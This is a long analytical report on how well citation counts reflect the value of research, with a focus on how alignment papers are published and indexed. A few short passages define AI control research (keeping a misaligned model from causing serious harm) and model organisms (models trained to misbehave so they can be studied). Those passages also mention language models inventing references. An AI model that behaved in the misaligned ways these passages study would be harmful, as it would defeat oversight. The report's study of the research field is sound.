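B = sum from t = 0 to p of (ℓ(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t))

For a paper with yearly citations of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the peak comes at age four and the line rises by 2.5 a year:

| Age | Citations | Line | Contribution to B |
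|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The total is 15. A paper that collected the same ten citations steadily, as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, would follow its line exactly and score 0. A paper whose citations peaked in the year it was published would also score 0.

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22,379,244 papers from more than a century of natural and social science. Most scores were low, but they ranged continuously from slightly below zero to 11,600, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. The highest score belonged to a 1906 chemistry paper on adsorption whose citations took off around 2002. Chance doesn't explain the high scores, because when the researchers reshuffled the citations among physics papers, the highest score was 30, while some real physics papers scored well over 1,000. They concluded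 that late recognition is not exceptional.

How much this should worry a funder depends on the score at which a paper counts as recognised late. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) notes that the coefficient leaves this choice to its user. A score of 33.21 puts a paper in the top 1%, which is more than 200,000 papers. For a paper with no citations before its peak, the formula simplifies to B = c(p) × (p − 1)/2. A paper that nobody cites until it receives ten citations at age eight therefore scores 35 and is in the top 1%, though few people would call it a neglected breakthrough. By contrast, Redner's *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review* (2005) found only 12 "revived classics" in physics, partly because he required more than 250 citations.

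Old papers have an advantage in this ranking, because B uses raw counts and researchers now publish far more papers, with longer reference lists. A late rise in citations also doesn't necessarily mean people had overlooked the idea. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper introducing principal component analysis ranks sixth, with an awakening in 2002, but statisticians had been using the method for decades by then, usually without citing Pearson.

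A little-cited paper has a tiny chance of taking off later. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) identified 989,205 physics papers that had no citations in their first five years. Only 52 of them, about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. In medicine, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) put the chance at about one in 1,000 for papers with few or no citations in five years. Ke and colleagues left out papers that nobody had ever cited, which were more than a third of the 35 million in their database. Filippo Radicchi, one of the team, said in *‘Sleeping beauty’ papers slumber for decades* (Cressey, 2015) that a paper still uncited after ten years would probably stay uncited forever.

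Like the novel articles of 2001, the top 1,000 sleeping beauties drew many citations from other disciplines. For about 80% of them, these made up at least three quarters of all citations. One is the 1955 paper in which Eugene Garfield proposed an index of citations, the ancestor of the Web of Science. Researchers mostly ignored it for almost 50 years, until the study of networks and the debate over journal impact factors made it relevant to new groups of people.

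### Successful papers that looked ordinary at first

Sleeping beauties are extreme cases. Funders more often face papers that get a respectable number of early citations and then turn out to be far more important than others with the same number. Reia and Fontanari (2021) examined this for 4,669 papers that the American Physical Society published between 1960 and 1968, in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*. All had at least ten citations within five years, which put them in roughly the top fifth.

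Reia and Fontanari followed each paper for 50 years and grouped the papers by the shape of their citation curves. Papers in the fastest group received more than half of their citations in the first two years, while the 374 papers in the slowest group received about 7%. The groups had similar citation counts after two years, so nobody could have used those counts alone to distinguish them. After 50 years, a paper in the slowest group had about a 60% chance of being among the most-cited tenth of the sample.

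Part of this result follows from arithmetic. A paper with 14 citations after two years ends with 28 if those are half of its total, and with 200 if they are 7%. If the groups have similar early counts, the slowest group must therefore finish highest. The similar early counts and the large share of slow papers in the top tenth are the informative findings. At a 60% chance each, the 374 slow papers would make up about 224 of its 467 papers, or nearly half.

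In Reia and Fontanari's data, two years of citations were of little use for choosing among papers that had all started well. They conclude more broadly that early counts are not useful for evaluating papers, and that even ten years of data would not reveal the future winners. That is too strong, because in their own data the typical citation count at ten years already rises from the fastest group to the slowest. Their sample also excludes the four fifths of papers with fewer than ten citations in five years, and early counts may be most useful for separating those papers from the rest. The citation model of Wang, Song and Barabási, fitted to ten years of data, did better than the alternatives for the slowest group but was still wrong by about 40% on average.

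### Breakthroughs that people passed over

Individual cases give some idea of why people overlook important work. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way to stop synthetic RNA from triggering an immune reaction. RNA carries the instructions cells use to make proteins, so doctors could in principle use synthetic RNA to make the body produce a vaccine or a drug, but cells reacted to it as they would to an infection. Karikó and Weissman noticed that natural RNA contains many chemically modified building blocks, and showed that adding such modifications to synthetic RNA suppressed the reaction.

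According to *Tributaries of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, three journals rejected the paper, and one regarded it as "an incremental advancement". That opinion was understandable, since biologists had long known about modified RNA. The finding was valuable because of what it made possible, but few people thought RNA medicines were likely to work. *From rejection to the Nobel Prize* (2023) attributes the delay of more than a decade before RNA vaccines to a lack of funding, the technology's perceived risks and widespread scepticism. The RNA vaccines for Covid-19 later relied on the discovery.

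Other work was overlooked because few researchers in the relevant field saw it. In 1956 Bruce Glick, Timothy Chang and George Jaap reported that chickens without an organ called the bursa of Fabricius failed to produce antibodies. This led to the discovery of the antibody-making cells now called B cells, after the bursa. *Bursectomised chickens and other breakthroughs*, in the London Review of Books, recounts that *Science* rejected the paper and it appeared in *Poultry Science*, which few immunologists read. Early citations in immunology would have been a poor measure of its merit.

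Researchers once had a good technical reason to turn away from neural networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* that simple networks with one trainable layer could not compute certain basic functions. They suspected that networks with more layers would be no more fruitful, and there was no well-known way to train them. Paul Werbos described one, now called backpropagation, in his 1974 doctoral thesis. It works out how much each connection contributed to an error. The method attracted little notice until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it in 1986. Minsky and Papert's proofs were correct, but they did not cover networks with more layers, and the pessimism about those networks was mistaken.

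These stories are easy to remember because the work succeeded. People rarely tell stories about papers that were rejected for good reason, unread theses that contained nothing useful, or breakthroughs that everyone recognised at once. A collection of famous cases therefore can't show how often neglected work turns out to be valuable, or how often breakthroughs are missed.

Suppose that out of a million papers, 900,000 have few citations after five years, and one in 1,000 of those, or 900, later becomes important. Suppose also that 2% of the other 100,000, or 2,000, become important. Nearly a third of the important papers would then have had few early citations, so historians could find many examples of late recognition. But a paper with more early citations would be 20 times as likely to become important. A lack of early citations may be weak or strong evidence against a paper, depending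 on the field, but stories of late recognition give no reason to treat it as evidence in the paper's favour.

RNA medicine, the chicken experiment and backpropagation each faced an identifiable obstacle that was separate from the quality of the work, such as a sceptical field or an audience in the wrong discipline. These cases suggest that a funder could also check whether such an obstacle explains a direction's low citation count. A direction with few citations is a better bet when there is an obvious reason for them.

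### Delays in a faster field

Most of these delays come from fields that move slowly. *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review* found that the average citation in those journals was to a paper 6.2 years old, and that the average rose to 11.7 years for papers with more than 100 citations. In machine learning, and in the alignment research that depends on it, popular methods and the models people study can change within two or three years.

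If everything in a field happened k times as fast, delays would shrink by a factor of k. In Wang, Song and Barabási's citation model, age enters only through (ln t − μ)/σ, so the speed-up lowers μ by ln k and changes nothing else. A paper's citation count at two years is then what it would have been at 2k years in the slower field. If alignment moved twice as fast as the average field in 2001, its two-year counts would correspond to the four-year row of the table above, where highly novel papers are already ahead. Moderately novel papers would be ahead at two years only in a field at least 4.5 times as fast. If the average citation in alignment were to a paper two years old, the physicists' 50 years would shrink to about 16.

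Some delays, however, don't depend on how fast a paper's own field moves. A paper whose main audience is in another discipline won't be widely recognised until researchers there find it. Researchers needed faster computers and larger datasets to show most of backpropagation's value, and they could have done little to get them sooner. An alignment method designed for systems more capable than today's may also be recognised late, because until such systems exist nobody can demonstrate that it works and few people have a reason to cite it.

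A fast-moving field may also be worse at recovering work it has missed. When researchers mostly read work from the past two years, a paper that fails to attract attention in that time may never be noticed. Someone else may later rediscover the idea and collect the citations for it, as happened in part with backpropagation. The original paper would then never be counted as a sleeping beauty, so the number of sleeping beauties would understate how much the field had overlooked.

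A paper that other researchers will discover in 50 years is of little use to a funder who expects human-level AI within a decade. The delays of four to nine years in the 2001 data are more relevant to that funder, because they are long enough for early citation counts to be misleading when a grant comes up for renewal, but short enough for the work to be recognised while it is still useful.

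## Whether attention follows quality: experiments and replication studies

A funder who could forecast citations perfectly would still need to know whether highly cited work is better. Researchers may cite a paper because it is good, or because earlier citations brought it to their attention. Citation records can't easily separate these explanations, because nobody can publish the same paper again to see whether it would attract as many citations.

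### The same songs in eight markets

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same market for pop songs several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, while the others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

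The researchers randomly assigned the people who saw download counts to one of eight "worlds". They saw only the counts from their own world, and every song started with zero downloads in every world. If a song did well in one world and badly in another, its quality couldn't explain the difference.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in random positions on a grid. In the second, people who could see the download counts got a list with the most downloaded song at the top.

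Visible counts made success more unequal. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have the same share of downloads and approaches 1 if a single song has nearly all of them. In both versions, all eight worlds were more unequal than the group without counts, and the sorted list increased inequality further.

Visible download counts also made a song's success harder to predict. The experiment measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds. A song with shares of 1%, 3% and 8% in three worlds has differences of 2, 5 and 7 percentage points, which average about 4.7. This average was higher across the eight worlds with visible counts than between random halves of the group without counts, and it was highest with the sorted list.

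A song's popularity in the group without counts was the measure of its quality. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank.

If researchers behave like these participants, very high and very low citation counts indicate something about quality, but the order of the papers in between depends largely on luck. A search engine that puts highly cited papers first has much the same effect as the sorted list. The winners' success will also look inevitable afterwards, because people within any one world seem to agree about which songs are good.

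One important weakness of the analogy is that researchers who build on a method find out whether it works and can stop using it, while people who download a free song never find out that they chose wrongly. The experiment also defined quality as popularity among people who couldn't see the download counts, so it can't show whether popular choices are correct by any other standard.

The experiment may understate the problem, because a participant could sample a good part of the 48 songs, while a researcher faces thousands of new papers a year and has to rely more on what others have picked out. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger outside their experiment.

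### Trials of promoting papers

The nearest equivalent for research is to promote some papers at random and count their citations later. Random assignment makes the promoted and unpromoted papers alike on average, including in qualities nobody can measure, so a difference in citations too large to be chance must come from the promotion. Most of these trials have used Twitter (now X), and their results disagree.

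The most favourable result comes from heart and lung surgery. In *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?*, Luc, Archer and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 112 articles into two equal groups. Surgeons with more than 50,000 followers between them tweeted the articles in one group. Over the next year, the tweeted articles gained an average of 3.1 citations and the others 0.7.

Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, doubted this almost at once. In *Intention to Tweet* (2020), he pointed out that the paper did not name its source of citation data and that he could find tweets for only 23 of the 56 articles. He then rebuilt the dataset from an appendix to an earlier paper. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Tweeting study yields no benefit* (2020) reports that after about 2.4 years the tweeted articles averaged 5.5 citations and the others 4.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The list also contained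 16 editorials and three reviews, which the trial was supposed to exclude. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2020), Luc and two co-authors replied that they stood by their data but would not share it, citing intellectual property rights. The original result deserves little weight without the data.

*Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Cȏté and colleagues, 2024) describes a more careful trial. The 11 authors were life scientists with roughly 4,000 to 48,000 followers each, and each took charge of one journal. Every month, a coordinator picked five new papers from the journal at random, and the scientist tweeted one and left the other four as controls. After ten rounds they had 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls. Three years later, the tweeted papers averaged 13.4 citations on Google Scholar and the controls 12.0, a 12% difference that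 was not statistically significant.

Branch and colleagues' trial did not detect an effect, but it doesn't show that there is none. The reported p-value implies that the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 11% to a gain of about 34%, and they calculate that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted papers to detect a 12% gain. The trial therefore can't support their conclusion that the scientific literature "appears to be resilient to attention gaming on social media". It also tested rather weak promotion, since each tweet led to only about 18 clicks on the paper.

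Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues (2025), in *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?*, report a trial of 177 neurosurgery articles, about half of which the journal had promoted with a single tweet. After one year, the promoted articles had 31% fewer citations than the others, a difference that was significant in one of the two statistical tests. A tweet is unlikely to put surgeons off citing an article, so the result was probably due to chance. In another small trial, chance could just as easily make useless promotion look effective.

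Other trials are consistent with a small effect or none. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* randomised 162 articles and found a median of one citation in both groups after about a year. Branch and colleagues also review a cardiology trial of 694 articles, in which tweeted articles received 12% more citations. But the tweeted articles were free to read for 24 hours, and the result is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for the wide variation in citation counts. In a headache journal, 24 papers promoted through an intensive campaign, with press releases, graphics and posts on several platforms, received 11% to 19% more citations, depending on the database.

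The largest trial tested paid recommendations instead of tweets. *Citation Advantage of Promoted Articles in a Cross-Publisher Distribution Platform* (Kudlow, Brown and Eysenbach, 2021) covered 3,200 articles. TrendMD, a company that places links to papers beside related articles on journal websites, promoted 1,600 of them for six months at a total cost of $9,600. After three years, the promoted articles averaged 48.1 citations, 28% more than the average of 37.5 for the others. The team included a TrendMD employee.

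| Trial | Articles | Follow-up | Average citations, promoted | Average citations, not promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luc and colleagues | 112 | 1 year | 3.1 gained | 0.7 gained |
| Same trial, reanalysed in The Scholarly Kitchen | 112 | 2.4 years | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Branch and colleagues | 550 | 3 years | 13.4 | 12.0 |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 177 | 4.5 years | 12.8 | 16.5 |
| Kudlow and colleagues | 3,200 | 3 years | 48.1 | 37.5 |

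The TrendMD effect is plausible because the links reached people who were already reading about the subject. But the promoted articles already averaged more citations before the promotion began (1.04 against 0.86). In the health and medical journals, which showed the largest benefit at 12 months, the starting averages were 3.10 and 1.93. The Scholarly Kitchen (2020) found one extreme outlier in the promoted group for those journals. Some of the 28% effect is therefore probably due to chance differences between the groups.

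The overall advantage also shrank, from 50% at one year to 28% at three. If early citations strongly attracted later ones, the promoted articles should have kept most of their percentage lead. The decline suggests that a citation lead created by promotion fades, although the outlier makes it hard to be sure.

Promotion raised faster signals of attention much more easily than it raised citations. Altmetric scores combine mentions in the news, on blogs and on social media. After three years, they were 81% higher for the tweeted papers in Branch and colleagues' trial. In Schmidt and colleagues' trial, they were about three times as high for the promoted articles. Evidence on Mendeley reader counts is mixed. Tweeting made no clear difference to them in the trial with 162 articles, but Kudlow and colleagues cite their own earlier trial, in which TrendMD raised them by 77% within four weeks. A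 funder who uses these signals because they arrive sooner should expect them to reflect publicity more than citations do.

### Machine-learning papers shared by prominent accounts

A tweet about fish or brain surgery reaches few people who will soon write a paper on the subject. In machine learning, many researchers use X to find new work, and a few accounts specialise in sharing it. In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied two of these accounts, run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki.

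They compared each shared paper with a similar one that the account had not shared. Both papers had to come from the same year and the same conference or journal, and to have similar numbers of authors with similar citation records. From the papers that met these conditions, they chose the one whose title and abstract were closest in topic. The median was 24 citations for 6,890 papers that AK shared and 14 for the matched papers. For 955 papers that Komatsuzaki shared, the median was 31, compared with 12 for the matched papers.

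Half of the shared papers had been public for less than a day, so the accounts weren't picking papers that were already highly cited, but they may have been good at spotting ones that would be. Unlike randomisation, matching can't balance differences that researchers haven't measured.

Weissburg and colleagues tried to deal with this by using peer reviewers' scores. Where both papers in a pair had scores, which was the case for 939 of 7,222 pairs, they found no significant difference. They also used the scores to adjust their estimate:

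effect = (difference in the share of papers that are highly cited) − (difference in the share that reviewers rated highly)

Before the adjustment, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to have above-median citations. If they were also, say, five points more likely to have above-median review scores, the adjustment would lower the estimate to 14 points. The adjusted estimates were smaller but stayed above zero in every version.

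The adjustment works only if the other differences between shared and matched papers affect review scores as much as they affect citations. That is doubtful, since review scores and citations are only weakly related in machine learning. Useful code or good timing could bring a paper many citations without impressing reviewers, and someone who shares papers for a living would notice both. All the shared papers had also appeared as preprints, while the matched papers only had to be free to read, so some matched papers may have started collecting citations later.

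The randomised trials therefore have the better design, but they tested weak promotion in other fields. The matched comparison covers strong promotion in the right field, but can't separate the effect of sharing a paper from the sharer's skill at choosing papers. To settle the question, the account owners could list the papers they want to share and then share a random half of them.

Even if sharing caused the whole difference in citations, a share by AK would multiply a typical paper's citations by about 1.7, and a share by Komatsuzaki by about 2.6. That is enough to change the order of two similar candidates, but it could not by itself produce the 13-fold gap between the funder's two research directions.

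### Papers that fail to replicate

If citations followed scientific value, findings that replicate should be cited more than findings that don't. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, tested this with 80 papers whose experiments three replication projects had repeated. The papers included 41 from psychology journals, 18 from economics journals and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. Half of them replicated, meaning that the new experiment found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

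Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations by the end of 2019 than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap was largest for papers in *Nature* and *Science*, and it did not shrink after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged that they had not replicated. Waiting for more citations would therefore not have helped a funder tell sound findings from unsound ones.

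*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, criticises the publicity for the paper of the same name. The press release said that papers that fail to replicate are cited "153 times more", but the paper found that they had 153 more citations.

The post also objects to sorting papers into replicable and nonreplicable by whether one new experiment passed a significance threshold, because a true effect can miss the threshold by chance. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied 13 measures of success to the same set of replications and found success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the measure. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used the size of the replicated effect instead of a pass or fail, an effect as large as the original was associated with 85 fewer citations than no effect, a result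 just short of statistical significance.

The difference does not appear everywhere. In the psychology project it was small and not significant, as Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge. Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* quotes a 2020 analysis which found that papers that failed to replicate spread through the literature as quickly as the others. It is safer to conclude that findings that replicated had no citation advantage than that they had a disadvantage.

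Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. This could explain why papers that fail to replicate are cited more, even if interesting research is no less reliable before journals select it. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers of each of four kinds: interesting and sound, interesting and unsound, dull and sound, and dull and unsound. If it rejects only the dull, unsound papers, half of the interesting papers it publishes are sound, compared with all of the dull ones. Readers who favor interesting papers will then cite more unsound work.

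A simpler explanation is that surprising results are more often flukes and also attract more attention. Selection by journals matters less where researchers can post preprints, but surprising results still attract attention. An alignment paper that reports dramatic misbehaviour in a model, or an unexpectedly simple fix, could get extra attention for the same reason.

### The case that citations do track quality

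The best evidence on the other side comes from Thelwall and colleagues, who compared citations with British experts' scores for about 1,000 times as many papers as the replication study covered. The correlations ranged from about 0.1 to about 0.5. Using the same conversion as for the earlier correlations, the more cited of two papers also has the higher score about 67% of the time at the highest correlation and about 53% of the time, barely better than chance, at the lowest.

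These results don't contradict the replication study. The British experts scored more than rigour and did not repeat any experiments, so they could have given a high score to a striking result that later failed to replicate. Citations may reflect what experts find important at the time, but not whether it is true.

Schmidt and colleagues argue that their trial supports a link between citations and quality, because publicity alone did not raise citations. Branch and colleagues similarly suggest that much-tweeted papers have more citations because good papers attract both. The trials count against the idea that citations simply follow exposure. But a paper can also attract citations because it covers a fashionable topic or supplies a widely needed benchmark, and no trial has randomly assigned either.

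### Bought, inflated and invented citations

The evidence so far concerns researchers who cite in good faith. Citation counts can also grow for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion of the work.

Self-citation is the most ordinary of these and can happen without bad intentions. A group that publishes ten papers a year and cites its own earlier method in each will add 15 citations in 18 months. That would be half the total of the smaller direction in the funder's example.

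Citations can also be bought. In *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers* (2025), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues reported buying 50 citations for a fictional scientist for $300. At $6 each, raising a direction from 30 citations to 400 would cost about $2,200, far less than a typical research grant. Legitimate promotion may be cheaper. If the TrendMD result were entirely real, the $9,600 would have bought nearly 17,000 extra citations, at about 57 cents each.

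Language models are another source of error because they sometimes produce references to papers that don't exist. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented references in some 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Invented references don't usually add to a real paper's citation count, but authors who fail to notice them probably haven't read all the real papers they cite either.

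Language models' suggestions can also distort citation counts even when the papers are real. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba and colleagues found that the models favoured papers that were already highly cited. Researchers who let a model choose their references are in much the same position as the participants who saw the sorted list of songs.

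### When funding depends on the count

People have more reason to manipulate a measure when money depends on the result. A measure that people use as a target tends to stop being a good measure, a principle known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Suppose citations correlate with quality at 0.4, and researchers then inflate their counts by amounts unrelated to quality. If the inflation varies as much from paper to paper as the original counts did, the correlation falls to 0.4/√2, or about 0.28. Inflation distorts the ranking most at the top, where a funder looks for candidates, because the researchers who inflated their counts most are most likely to be there.

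After a 2010 reform, Italian academics in many fields had to pass thresholds based partly on citations to qualify for professorships. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, found that the share of Italian papers' citations that came from within Italy then rose faster than the equivalent share in comparable countries. They attribute the rise to authors citing themselves and each other more.

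Researchers can also respond honestly, by moving to topics where more people will cite them. In alignment, this would draw them towards the areas that already have the most researchers. Work on neglected problems would become harder to fund, even if nobody bought citations.

A funder might not notice citation inflation, because authors who inflate their early counts can also inflate later ones. Early citations could therefore continue to predict later citations even after both had lost much of their connection with quality. Early citations predicted long-term impact fairly well for the Italian papers in Abramo and colleagues' study, which collected those citations while the new rules were in force.

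## How alignment research is published and what citation counts miss

Citation counts can mislead even when nobody has manipulated them, because they include only what a database has recorded. This is a bigger problem in alignment than in medicine or physics, where most results appear in journals. Alignment researchers publish in many places, some of which databases cover poorly.

### Where the work appears

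In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared AI safety research with AI ethics research, which deals with matters such as bias and accountability. For ethics, they took every paper from two conferences. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to safety, so they started with 383 papers from earlier work and collected another 1,397 from 35 laboratories and research groups and from individual researchers. They left out blog posts, which usually lack the structured records such a study needs.

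Many alignment papers first come out as preprints, and some later appear at general machine-learning conferences. AI companies also publish research on their own websites, sometimes nowhere else. When they release a new model, they often publish a system card describing how they tested the model and what risks they found. Researchers also post results and arguments on forums such as LessWrong, where readers vote on them. Some work never comes out. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, had decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons.

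Juric and colleagues searched three databases for safety research in January 2020. Web of Science had especially little. Google Scholar had a lot, but the quality varied, so they tuned their searches on Scopus as a compromise. They warned that much of the interesting work appeared only in preprints, blogs and blog comments, which made people more likely to reinvent ideas.

OpenAlex, a free index, includes most papers from the preprint server arXiv but omits papers that companies publish only on their own websites. In early 2025, Strauss, Moure and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They searched by institution, so OpenAlex may have held some Anthropic papers without linking them to the company. They then added papers, but not system cards, from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites and took missing citation counts from Google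 Scholar. This gave Anthropic a total of 8,127 citations.

Even this more careful dataset left out the final version of InstructGPT, OpenAI's paper on training language models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. The dataset included an earlier version under another title, but with no citation count. Strauss and colleagues therefore credited OpenAI with 17,709 citations in total, about 42% fewer than if the final version had been included.

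Citations can also go to one version of a work and not another. Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish on a website called Transformer Circuits, and some of their papers are also on arXiv. A former member of the team said in a comment on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* that the arXiv copies had close to zero citations. Someone who looked up only those copies would conclude that hardly anyone had used the work.

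### What a conference count leaves out

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) provides the most complete count of alignment papers at conferences. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety papers.

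| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 areas. Interpretability was the largest, with 657 papers. Only nine papers were about control, which aims to prevent a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Five were about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour.

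The count excludes workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety research, so these small numbers don't mean that hardly anyone works on control. The count is intended as a record of how safety is entering mainstream machine learning, not as a study of the whole safety field. But a funder who counted only citations from these conference papers would get a distorted picture. A control paper cited by all the other control papers would have eight citations from its own area, while an interpretability paper could get eight from about 1% of its area.

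The classification is also uncertain. Each paper could go into only one area, so the model may have put some control papers under monitoring, which had 53 papers. The line between safety and neighbouring subjects, such as fairness or the truthfulness of models, is unclear. The researchers wanted to score each paper's relevance to catastrophic risk, but found that language models judged this poorly and that people sometimes disagreed about it too.

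Leaving out informal work can reverse the apparent trend in research output. The 2020 database of research on the safety of transformative AI, which Steinhardt criticised for its selection rules, had 92 technical papers from 2019 and 82 from 2020. When blog posts and other web content are included, the total rises from 125 to 161. Its compilers collected blog posts haphazardly, so the rise may not be real, but the fall in papers is no better evidence that researchers were doing less.

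The people who write safety papers have also changed. In 2019, five of the nine conference papers were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text were. The search probably missed about a tenth of these links, far too few to explain the change. Most of the conference papers that could cite alignment research now come from people outside the dedicated organisations, who may cite it for reasons that have little to do with whether it makes advanced AI safer.

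### How growth inflates the counts

The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 999 in 2026, even without NeurIPS. A work cited by a constant share of these papers would therefore gain about ten times as many citations in 2026 as in 2023. If that share were 5%, a standard reference published at the start of 2022 would have collected about 7 citations from these papers by the end of 2023. One published at the start of 2025 would already have about 87, even though researchers find it no more useful.

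This calculation applies to works that keep a constant share of a growing field's attention. Most papers don't, because new papers compete with them for places in reference lists. Suppose every safety paper cites ten safety papers from the year before. The 101 papers from 2023 would then receive 3,700 citations from the 370 papers published in 2024, or about 37 each. Papers from 2024 would receive about 20 each from the 744 papers published in 2025, and papers from 2025 would receive about 13 each from the 999 published in 2026. The average of 13 will rise once NeurIPS is included, but probably not to 37.

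The average early citation count therefore depends on how fast the field is growing, not on how large it is. Papers published just before a surge in growth get the most early citations, whatever their quality. If the interpretability direction in the funder's example began just before many researchers entered that subject, some of its 400 citations reflect good timing.

### Normalising without agreed borders

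Field normalisation can correct for this. In the example above, a 2023 paper with 37 citations and a 2025 paper with 13 would both score 1. But to calculate the averages, an analyst needs to decide which papers belong to the field, and people who have tried to list alignment papers have defined the field very differently.

Some definitions of safety research, such as the one Strauss and colleagues used, include work on bias and privacy, while the conference classification puts fairness in a separate category. According to *How we define AI safety*, a page from the Emerging Technology Observatory, staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology labelled articles as safety research or not, revising their definition as they went. The observatory then trained a model to imitate their judgements. This makes the labels more consistent, but a different definition could also have been reasonable.

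Researchers can also build a list of papers by following citations. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, by a newcomer to the field, started with about 350 papers and collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's model Claude classified about 3,000 of these as safety papers, and the database has since grown to nearly 4,000. This method favours subjects close to the starting papers and can easily miss work outside the main citation network, so an average citation count calculated from such a list would probably be too high.

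Including AI ethics in the field would roughly double the number of papers in the comparison group. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on either subject at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed.

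| Source | Where the papers come from | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 mixed with ethics |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Earlier work, 35 organisations and individual researchers | 1,780 |
| Strauss and colleagues | Five companies and six universities, 2020–March 2025 | 1,178, including bias and privacy |
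| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | Mostly papers that cite known safety papers | Nearly 4,000 |

Safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. Among authors with at least two papers, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship links were within the same field. Only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other in the co-authorship network, compared with the 21.5% expected if the field labels had been assigned at random.

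The evidence is weaker for another point they stress, that the connection between the camps depends heavily on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Shuffling the labels at random only lowered the figure to 52.9%, so this dependence is mostly a feature of the network as a whole.

People can cite researchers they would never work with, so citation patterns may differ from co-authorship patterns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both groups worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Still, if citations follow social ties even loosely, a safety paper's early citations will mostly reflect safety researchers' opinions of it. A method that would also help people who audit deployed systems for bias might not be cited for that use within 18 months.

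A narrower comparison group avoids mixing different communities but leaves fewer papers to average. Suppose one of nine control papers has 500 citations and the other eight have ten each. The average is about 64, so the one famous paper pulls the scores of the other eight below 0.2. Comparing them with safety papers in general would give a steadier average, but that average would largely reflect how often interpretability researchers cite each other.

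The choice of which papers count as alignment research can also decide which paper ranks first. Steinhardt pointed out that the 2020 database included one 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues but omitted another on how well image classifiers cope with corrupted images. The missing paper had four times as many citations and would have led that year's list by a wide margin. The compilers added it, but expected their selection rules to exclude it at the next review.

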